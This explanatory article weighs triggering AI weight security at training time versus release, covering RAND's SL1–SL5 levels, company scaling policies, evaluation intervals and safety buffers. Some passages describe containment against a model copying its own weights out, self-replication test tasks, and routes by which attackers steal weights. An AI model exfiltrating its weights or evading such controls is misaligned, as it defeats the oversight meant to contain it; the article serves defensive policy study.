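# Triggering model weight security requirements at training time rather than at release

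## What it means to trigger weight security during training

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, over weeks or months, until the model produces useful output. Anyone who copies them can run the model and alter it. Weight security means protecting them from theft. Developers, researchers and legislators disagree about whether strong protection should become compulsory before a training run starts, once a model shows or seems likely to show a dangerous ability, or only when the developer offers the model to outside users. The last of these is a release-time trigger. A training-time trigger makes protection compulsory before or during training, whether or not anyone plans a release.

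The US research organisation RAND focused on weights in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they combine everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

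### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to avoid losing work to a hardware failure and to let staff compare versions. Each checkpoint is a working model with the abilities it has gained so far. An early checkpoint is weaker than later ones, but a well-equipped thief can train it further.

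Evaluation means testing checkpoints, including for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Release normally means giving others access through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, though some developers publish the weights. These stages overlap, since staff may test and use a model while reinforcement learning continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A model that looks harmless at the end of pretraining may therefore become harmful later.

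A model's weights can exist for months before release. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect weights. Three of them (training, research and internal deployment) can come before any customer has access. The other two are the public interface and installation on another organisation's machines.

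### Protection against thieves, and containment of the model

RAND grades protection by the strength of the attacker it should stop, on a scale from SL1 to SL5:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs and completely untargeted attacks.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
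- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at the top of the scale as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. If that is right, a rule that requires stronger security for dangerous models mostly means a move to SL4 or beyond. RAND warned that some measures for the highest levels could take years to put in place.

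Unlike weight security, containment limits what a model can reach or affect, in case the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. Developers often announce the two together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which describes stricter controls for an unreleased model called Astra, lists stronger weight protection and encryption alongside restricted network access and sandboxed execution (running code in a sealed-off environment). Encrypting stored weights will not stop a model with internet access from attacking somebody else's server, and a sandbox around the model's code will not stop an employee from copying a checkpoint out of storage.

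Some measures serve both purposes. A cap on outgoing network traffic hinders both a thief and a model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats as a kind of insider threat. The terminology adds to the confusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses "security measures" to mean limits on what AI systems can access or affect, which is containment. A developer can tighten "security" in this sense a good deal while its weights remain about as easy to steal as before.

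### Four moments at which a duty can start

The earliest time to trigger security requirements is before the training run. The developer then knows how much computing power it will use, the data and design, and how its previous models turned out. It has no direct evidence about the new model, which does not exist yet. A rule that starts here has to either rely on a stand-in for danger, such as a compute threshold (a number of training operations above which the rule applies), or cover every large run by default. RAND allowed for the second option when it suggested that strict measures might apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Because the promise covers training, Anthropic can keep it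 only by judging in advance what a run is likely to produce.

A forecast can trigger the duty to secure the weights during the training run or shortly before it. Staff compare early results with curves fitted to smaller or older models and estimate whether the finished model will cross a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. The advantage is lead time between the trigger and the dangerous ability itself. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, discussed lead times for safety and security measures in December 2023. Under a later version, models that have reached the "Critical" level, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need additional safeguards during development regardless of release plans. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, reproduces this trigger.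 A forecast can overestimate or underestimate the finished model's abilities.

Testing a checkpoint replaces the estimate with a measurement. Amazon's policy, for example, promises security measures once the company determines that a model has reached a critical threshold, and the AI developer Magic promises them if and when it observes evidence of proficiency in the areas it worries about. A test result holds only for the checkpoint tested and the prompts and tools the testers used, and more training may raise it. By the time of the test, the weights have also already been stored under the old protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that variants a company builds for internal research and never intends to sell may not get any evaluation that could trigger stricter rules.

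At release the developer has the finished weights, a full set of test results and often months of experience from internal use, which is more information than at any earlier point. Release is also a sensible time to require safeguards against misuse by customers, who have no access until then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly requires misuse safeguards for a model at the "High" level to be in place before external deployment, while security controls apply during development. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must cover development as well.

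### Why protect weights before release

The argument for an early trigger starts from the fact that a model's abilities are in its weights. Release gives more people access to those abilities but does not create them, so a copy stolen the day before release is as capable as one stolen the day after. One small qualification is that a thief with few chips may get less out of the copy than the developer does, because recent models owe part of their performance to heavy computation when they are used. This matters much less for a state than for a criminal group.

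A developer can monitor conversations, close accounts and train a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these safeguards work only as long as the weights stay securely in the developer's possession. A thief can run the model on other machines, where no one is monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing. Openly published weights already present this problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody can recall them. Theft of an unreleased model may be even worse, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions for research and testing, which lack the trained refusals a thief would otherwise have to remove.

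Theft is also irreversible, and so, to a degree, is training. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares training with public release and internal use. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it, which ends misuse through its interface. If internal use turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop using the model. But stopping a training run leaves the weights on disk, where someone can still steal them. Unless the developer deletes every copy, that risk continues even if it never trains or sells anything again. METR concludes that testing before release does little about theft and that developers should secure their weights before they build more powerful models. It compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where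 strict security applies long before deployment.

It is hard to say how likely such a theft is. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were then among the best, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both leaks came after the developer had shared copies with outsiders, so neither is an example of a break-in at a training cluster. But the public record is a poor guide, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

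### The case for waiting

Most of the models a developer trains are not dangerous. They include small experiments, failed runs and models that turn out no more capable than ones already on the market. Strictly protecting all of them would spend money and staff time on files of little use to a thief. Even *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which calls for a floor of about SL4 for riskier internal models, accepts that not every internal model needs extra measures. It also warns that proposals that ignore the cost of implementation will produce more inertia.

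Security requirements are also more burdensome during training, because researchers need to inspect the model, modify it, and restart it when something breaks, whereas customers need only its answers. The people RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought that most work does not require the ability to read out the full weights, and that interfaces that resist copying could therefore considerably ease the conflict between security and research.

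There is little evidence on the cost. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter controls it introduced in the summer of 2026, when it also paused some work on Astra. But the controls it described in most detail were isolation, network limits and monitoring, so its report shows that strict rules in a research environment are expensive, not what weight protection alone would cost.

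Two further points favour waiting. Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights anyway, so the weights have some protection before a trigger, though a company's potential losses may be much smaller than the public's. An unreleased model is also a less obvious target if outsiders do not know it exists; METR, despite its general position, concedes that secrecy provides some security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

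### One invented model under four rules

A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates the differences. Its developer has ordinary company security and must move to a stronger level when the trigger fires. Heron is released seven months after pretraining ends, as GPT-4 was. The other dates are arbitrary.

- 1 March 2027: pretraining starts.
- 1 May 2027: staff forecast that Heron will cross a dangerous capability threshold.
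- 1 July 2027: pretraining ends, and reinforcement learning follows.
- 10 August 2027: Heron crosses the threshold, though nobody knows it yet.
- 1 September 2027: a test of a checkpoint reveals the ability.
- 1 October 2027: staff begin to use Heron internally.
- 1 February 2028: the developer releases Heron.

The table counts days under the weaker protection, assuming in all but the last column that the upgrade is instant. The last column assumes that the upgrade takes 90 days, that work on it begins only when the trigger fires, and that any run or release that needs the stronger protection waits until the upgrade is finished.

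| Trigger | Date it fires | Days under weaker protection | Of these, days after the threshold | Days after the threshold if the upgrade takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 1 March 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast | 1 May 2027 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Test of a checkpoint | 1 September 2027 | 184 | 22 | 112 |
| Release | 1 February 2028 | 337 | 175 | 265 |

With an instant upgrade, the checkpoint test looks nearly as good as the forecast. With a 90-day upgrade, the checkpoint test leaves a dangerous model exposed for almost four months. Pausing the run on 1 September would not help, because the dangerous checkpoints would still be in storage. The forecast gives 101 days of warning, so the upgrade finishes only 11 days before Heron crosses the threshold. A forecast three weeks later would have left the model exposed for 10 days. Under the rule that applies before the run, training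 starts on 30 May instead of 1 March, unless the developer began the upgrade by 1 December 2026.

Suppose Heron never becomes dangerous and the test on 1 September clears it. If security could be upgraded instantly, the rule that applies before the run would have kept staff under strict controls unnecessarily for 184 days. The rule based on the forecast, which was mistaken in this case, would have done so for 123 days, and a rule that waited for the test would not have imposed the controls at all.

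## 2023 and 2024: evaluation intervals and safety buffers in the first company policies

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first large developer to publish a policy that made further training conditional on weight security. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the general scheme and explained it publicly a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer names the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, tests for early signs of them, and stops scaling up if the signs appear before the protection is ready. METR argued that a developer needs strong security against weight theft before it builds, for example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to METR, a developer that lacks this security should protect the weights as well as it can and train no more models with that ability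 until its security improves.

OpenAI published a comparable policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later debate started from the method in these first versions, which was to test the model each time it had grown by a fixed factor and to design the tests to give early warning. All three companies have since replaced those versions (Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026).

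### What had to be secure, and when

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would belong at ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model also qualified if further work costing less than 1% of its training could make it meet either condition. Refusals did not count in a model's favour, because retraining could probably remove them within that budget. The level applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of training, such as after pretraining but before safety training.

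Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, its security would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from doing so without significant expense. The policy set this deadline at the point in training when the warning tests for ASL-3 came back positive, so a checkpoint's test result triggered the requirement, not the start of the run. Anthropic also promised to make internal forecasts before each run, but only to inform executives and the board, and it stated that the forecasts were not hard commitments.

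Under the policy, if a test gave a warning and the stronger security was ready, staff would switch it on and continue training. If it was not ready, they would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic would develop new tests and revise the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model turned out to have already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and a group including its chief executive and head of security would decide whether to delete them.

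OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave more weight to forecasts. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would base security decisions on the model's rating before any safeguards. If a model reached at least "high" in any area, or if OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security against theft by the time the model reached that level. Training could continue in the meantime, and OpenAI would restrict further development only when a model reached, or was on course for, "critical".

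In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting, redo their projections, and conclude that the next model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. In response to this forecast, OpenAI stops development until safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "high", and strengthens its security against any thieves the new ability would attract.

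OpenAI did not say how probable a forecast had to be to trigger the security measures, and it set no general standard for which attackers they should stop. Its own security team would both assess the measures and carry them out. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but called it very vague and thought its "critical" thresholds were too high. The non-profit SaferAI wanted an explicit standard for every level. It argued that a developer should be able to stop everyone except state-sponsored thieves when training a "medium" model, and a state that spends billions on the theft when training a "high" one.

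Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Dragan, King and Dafoe presented in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), described four grades of security above ordinary industry practice, running from roughly RAND's SL3 to SL5. It also listed seven dangerous abilities, called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but the company had not yet decided which grade of security each ability called for. If a model set off the early warning tests before suitable security was ready, the company would halt development or deployment, or add further checks such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a critical level unprotected. It hoped to implement the whole framework by early 2025.

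Anthropic and OpenAI both called this kind of protection "containment measures", meaning measures against the risks of merely possessing a dangerous model. Those risks included the model escaping by itself, but Anthropic's ASL-3 measures mainly addressed theft.

### Effective compute

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities take time, and Anthropic expected them to require extra training of the model first. Companies could not run these tests continuously, so each needed a rule for when a model had changed enough to be tested again. The number of training operations is a poor guide because methods improve, so a newer model can outperform an older one that used the same number. All three companies therefore used effective compute, which adjusts for better methods.

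Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. In the simplest case, if a new run uses twice as many operations as the last one, and better methods get the same result from a third of the operations, its effective compute is 2 × 3 = 6 times as large. Google DeepMind described a single figure that combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

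Nobody knows the multiplier for better methods in advance, so developers have to infer it from results. Anthropic suggested one way to do this using cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The developer plots loss against computing power for models trained with the old methods, then measures the new model's loss and reads off how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match it.

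The answer can depend on how the developer measures growth. Suppose it trains a model a third the size of its predecessor on nine times as much text, because small models are cheaper to run. Training operations grow roughly with size times data, so the run uses three times as many. But the new model may predict text no better than the old one, in which case the developer would find threefold growth if it counted operations and none if it compared loss.

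Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, while security rules are meant to address only a few dangerous skills. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its definition to fit that purpose more closely. A K-fold increase now meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times the computing power would have given the older model. Anthropic planned to track this on a mix of data weighted towards subjects such as coding and science, and called the measurement an open research question.

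Neither definition fully covered gains made after pretraining through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), so Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added a limit in calendar time.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that calls for a test | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times (an aim) |
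| Other occasions for a test | Every 3 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough, or any non-trivial change in ability | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Buffer below the dangerous level | 6 times (an aim) | No figure | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Deadline for stronger security | Before training continues past a warning | By the time a model reaches "high" | Before a model reaches a critical level |

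### A 100-day run

A hypothetical 100-day training run illustrates the intervals in days. It adds effective compute at a steady rate and ends with 10 times as much as the developer's previous model, so it matches that model's effective compute on day 10 and reaches twice that amount on day 20.

Tests at every doubling of effective compute fall on days 20, 40 and 80. With tests at every fourfold rise, the only one during the run falls on day 40, because the next would be due at 16 times the old model's effective compute and the run stops at 10 times. Suppose a dangerous ability appears on day 50, when the run reaches 5 times. Under the doubling rule, staff find it on day 80, after the weights have spent 30 days under the weaker protection. Under the fourfold rule, they don't find it until the run ends and they test the finished model, by which time the weights have spent 50 days under that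 protection.

However, a comparison based on one date can mislead. A sixfold rule, with its single test on day 60, would detect this ability sooner than either of the others. The table therefore also gives the longest possible delay and the average delay for an ability equally likely to appear at any time between day 10 and day 100. Each rule includes a test on the last day.

| Rule | Days with a test | Delay if the ability appears on day 50 | Average delay | Longest delay |
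|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 30 days | 14 days | 40 days |
| Every fourfold rise | 40, 100 | 50 days | 25 days | 60 days |
| Every sixfold rise | 60, 100 | 10 days | 23 days | 50 days |

The doubling rule is clearly better on average. The sixfold rule does slightly better than the fourfold rule only because its test happens to fall near the middle of this run. In a much longer run, the sixfold rule would be the slowest.

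The example assumes that effective compute rises steadily and that tests give instant, correct answers. In real training, compute may rise unevenly, and Anthropic later allowed about a month for a full assessment, which could delay the day-40 result to day 70. Tests on an unfinished model can also miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out, a problem that Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 and that researchers have since studied in more detail. The day-100 test comes from the separate practice of testing before deployment, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in the companies' policies alongside tests during and after training. The fourfold rule would not require that test, because the run has grown only 2.5 times since day 40. A three-month limit would not require it either if the clock restarts with each test, because three months after day 40 is about day 130.

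### How much warning a buffer gives

The example also assumes that a test detects an ability only once the model has it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind meant their tests to give a warning before then. Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning when a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the example, that level is 5 times the old model's effective compute, so the warning would come at 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83 times, the old model's effective compute. The old model had already passed that point, so staff would have been warned before the run began.

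A far smaller buffer would have been enough. The run is at 4 times on day 40, so any test that gives warning a factor of 1.25 ahead would do so ten days before the ability appears. The fourfold rule looks poor in the example only because the example has no buffer.

In general, a scheme is safe if the buffer is larger than the interval, even in the worst case, where a model just misses triggering the warning and then goes untested for a full interval. With Anthropic's numbers, the first test might find the model short of the dangerous level by a factor of slightly more than 6. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, when the model is still short by a factor of about 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue while staff run the tests. If a steady run reaches the second test on day 40, it reaches the dangerous level on day 60, which leaves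 20 days for testing.

Google DeepMind's figures leave no such margin, since 6 ÷ 6 is 1. In the worst case, its second test would come just as the model reached the critical level. However, the company wanted tests that it was confident a model would trigger at least a factor of six before that level, so some might have been triggered earlier. OpenAI's doubling rule requires a buffer of only slightly more than two, but the beta framework did not specify a buffer size.

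A large buffer requires a developer to protect, or stop training, models with only a sixth of the effective compute that would make them dangerous. In the hypothetical run, the strict controls would be in force for all 100 days, including the 50 before the model has the dangerous ability. METR warned that it was uncertain whether anyone could build tests that reliably catch the early signs without constantly raising false alarms.

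There was also no established way to turn "six times" into a test. For the ability to survive and spread without human help, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected machines, each of which should take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic chose half as a cautious threshold to create the buffer. These are sensible reasons to expect an early warning, but they do not show that a model which passes three of the five tasks still has a sixfold buffer.

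### Abilities that appear between two tests

SaferAI raised the most direct objection to the fourfold interval, in comments on OpenAI's beta framework. Citing research by Olsson and colleagues, it said that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power and substantially changed the risks a model posed. Another ability might then emerge over a threefold increase or less, so a developer that tests at every fourfold increase could find no sign of it in one test and the complete ability in the next. SaferAI therefore called Anthropic's interval potentially unsafe and praised OpenAI for choosing to test at every doubling, if OpenAI could keep to it.

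In-context learning is a general skill that is not dangerous by itself, and one case over a fivefold range is weak evidence about what happens over a threefold range. The objection still matters because it applies to the buffer as much as to the interval. A warning test measures a weaker form of the dangerous ability, or a simpler skill that comes before it. If an ability goes from absent to complete over a threefold rise, a test of the ability itself can give at most a threefold warning, so a sixfold buffer has to rely on testing a related skill that improves earlier. Testing more often would shorten the delay in detection but could not raise that threefold limit.

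SaferAI put more hope in forecasting. It urged OpenAI to work out how dangerous abilities grow with scale, so that a developer could predict before a run when the model would cross a threshold, and prepare from the start. It also saw a risk that a developer relying on tests alone might respond to each warning by going back to the last checkpoint and changing the training until the warning stopped. The resulting model could have the same underlying ability but do badly on the test. A model just below the limit in every area might also be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single limit.

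Anthropic's policy already answered this in part. Its tests would give warning before a model reached the dangerous level, and for higher safety levels Anthropic expected that it might test at every doubling or use a larger buffer. It had a practical reason not to test that often from the start, since a rushed or superficial test can miss an ability that a slower one would find. In October 2024, on a page of policy updates that it still maintains, Anthropic (2026) judged that abilities were for the moment improving fairly smoothly with scale, which would make a sudden jump between tests unlikely. SaferAI's example suggests the opposite, and neither side offered measurements of how the dangerous abilities had grown.

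In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed how much a model's abilities could change within one evaluation interval. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of repairing or extending existing software, working through several files on its own. Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable model, solved 38%. Yet the new model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have required the full set of safety tests. Software skill is closely related to the abilities in Anthropic's autonomy tasks, so this result suggests that the interval only loosely tracked at least one of the abilities the policy was meant to monitor.

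Anthropic still tested the model for weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly final version before release. The model did better than Claude 3 Opus in areas relevant to risk but stayed below all of Anthropic's warning levels, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. The rule did no harm in this case, but the company's own choice, not the fourfold trigger, led to the tests.

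### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published a revised policy and a review of how well it had followed the first one. Anthropic reported several departures and judged that each had posed minimal risk to the safety of its models.

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had given staff time to improve their elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability.
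- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Staff had not always let the model reason step by step before answering, or taken the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.
- It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others it considered better, without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.

The three-day delay matters much less than the problem with the buffer. Anthropic said that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", and that it had instead relied on observation and rough estimates. The fourfold interval was calculated to be safe on the assumption of a sixfold buffer. Without that figure, nobody could say whether a model that narrowly passed one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic accepted that it might need quantitative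 predictions in future.

Weak elicitation makes the problem worse by using up part of any buffer. Suppose better prompting would improve a model as much as doubling its effective compute. If a test without that prompting appears to leave a sixfold buffer, the actual buffer is threefold, which is smaller than the fourfold interval between evaluations. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had missed much, and began keeping a systematic record of such gaps.

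The revised policy kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar limit from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A more careful test is less likely to miss an ability, but improvements from prompting, tools and fine-tuning could now accumulate for twice as long before anyone had to test for their effects.

Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with two requirements. Its staff had to make an informal forecast of how results would change before the next round of evaluations, and they had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold even with foreseeable improvements after training. If they could not show this, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and move it to the ASL-3 Security Standard. If the full standard was not ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave equal assurance, such as keeping the weights on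 an isolated network. If that was not possible either, it would delete the weights. Until the standard was in place, it would also pause pretraining of any model that had become as capable as the one that required the standard.

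## 2024 and 2025: RAND's security levels and the time and cost of reaching them

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed for the possibility that a model would need stronger protection before that protection was ready. How likely this is depends on how long the protection takes to build, which the first company policies did not specify. RAND had taken up the question earlier that year in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It observed that the companies had promised security in proportion to risk without concrete plans for how to provide it, and offered its five security levels as a rough blueprint.

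### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and six were government specialists in national security. The others came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. The researchers also drew on academic papers, government guidance and press reports. They defined five classes of attacker, one for each security level, based on the resources behind a single operation.

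| Level | People in the attacking team | Time spent | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The SL3 class also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise but already have access.

RAND then listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. They range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to tampering with suppliers' products, entering buildings, and bribing or threatening staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of real targets. With the experts' help, RAND scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score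 of 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for a state's top-priority operations. Nine of the 38 routes are largely out of reach for anyone weaker than a state, based on the published scores, though RAND counts eight in its text. They include placing a spy among job candidates and reading the faint signals that computers give off.

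Another route, the existence of extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, scores 5 for any state operation. It is especially relevant to training because a training run routinely produces extra copies as checkpoints. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have copied weights to various servers inside the company, though every copy needs the same protection. From SL3 upwards, researchers cannot make their own copies. A developer that moves from SL2 to SL3 during a run therefore has to find and secure every existing copy.

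RAND turned the routes into levels by assigning each defence to the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding by the route it blocks, then adjusting the result with the experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed profoundly about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A rule that requires SL5 sets a clear goal, but experts do not agree on which measures would achieve it.

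### What each level demands

SL1 consists of encryption, access controls, logs and sensible password rules. Modern cloud services include much of this. SL2 applies good industry practice throughout the company. Weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tests the defences. Everyone on the relevant development team may still have access to the weights, and RAND warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks at this level.

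SL3 changes how researchers work, because even authorised staff can no longer freely read the weights. RAND offers three alternatives:

- Staff use a reviewed interface that performs only certain operations. For reinforcement learning, it could accept inputs and training signals and return the results without revealing the weights.
- Staff run any code they like on a secure machine that lets very little data out.
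- Staff work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

At most 100 people may use the second option, at most 50 may use the third, and at most 20 may have the ability to copy the weights. The company also needs at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its workforce if that is larger. It must have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

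The second option relies on the size of the weights. Suppose they take up one terabyte and the machine may release 1% of that, or 10 gigabytes, per year. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 years to copy everything. But a compressed copy may work nearly as well, and part of a model may already be dangerous, so RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. The theft would then take ten years. At SL4, hardware limits apply to every outgoing connection, with a suggested total of 5% per year. Copying all the weights would then take 20 years, or two years if the useful part is ten times smaller. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some calling it extremely useful and others calling it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

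At SL4, the weights sit in a physically separate installation, and all traffic passes through special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions. RAND also asks for four independent layers of defence and for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor.

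SL5 doubles the layers to eight and adds armed guards, a ban on working alone with the system, and protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. The developer keeps the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving all of it would probably require help from the national security community.

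RAND listed eight urgent measures, such as centralising all copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access, and thought a company that prioritised them could complete most of them in about a year. It wrote that developing and deploying the defences needed against the most capable states "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave the five years as an example rather than a calculated estimate, and it gave no separate figure for SL4.

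### What RAND says about when protection should begin

RAND wrote that its levels do not by themselves imply how secure any model has to be, and that the choice of level depends on the model's abilities, the threat they pose, and whether others can already get the same abilities elsewhere. It did not propose a training-time trigger, or any compute threshold, test result or date at which a developer must move from one level to the next.

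RAND did, however, list training among the environments its measures should cover, and it expected a developer at SL5 to house the training environment on a completely isolated network. The weights must always be on that network or in a sealed device. If initial training cannot take place inside such a device, the developer trains the model on the isolated network and loads the weights into a device there. So once someone has decided that a model needs SL5, the protection covers its first checkpoint, but RAND did not specify who makes that decision or when.

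RAND urged companies to start preparing isolated networks and special hardware soon, whether or not any current model needed them, because the work would take years. Supporters of early triggers can fairly cite RAND to show that the work is slow and that its guidance covers training, but not to support a rule that a training run must wait until the work is done.

### From a scale to a specification

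RAND's later work dealt with who could make companies adopt such measures, and with secrets other than weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI, from legally enforced standards to voluntary cooperation. They expected legally enforced standards to provide the most security, including against states, and to impose the greatest burden on industry. Under the enforced regime they outline, a developer registers a model, assesses it, receives a risk tier and submits a security plan for approval and inspection. Their summary does not tie any of these steps to a stage of training.

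*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better. Unlike weights, these are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal one. A developer could therefore keep every checkpoint secure and still leak some of the know-how that made the model capable.

Meanwhile, the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brought AI companies and security specialists together to turn SL5 into something a company could build. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, wrote in *Security* in May 2025 that the group had about 40 people and wanted to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, later reported more than 50 participants. By March 2026, when the group published version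 0.1 of its standard, the technical side alone had 100 people. The group aimed to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company activate it within six months of deciding to.

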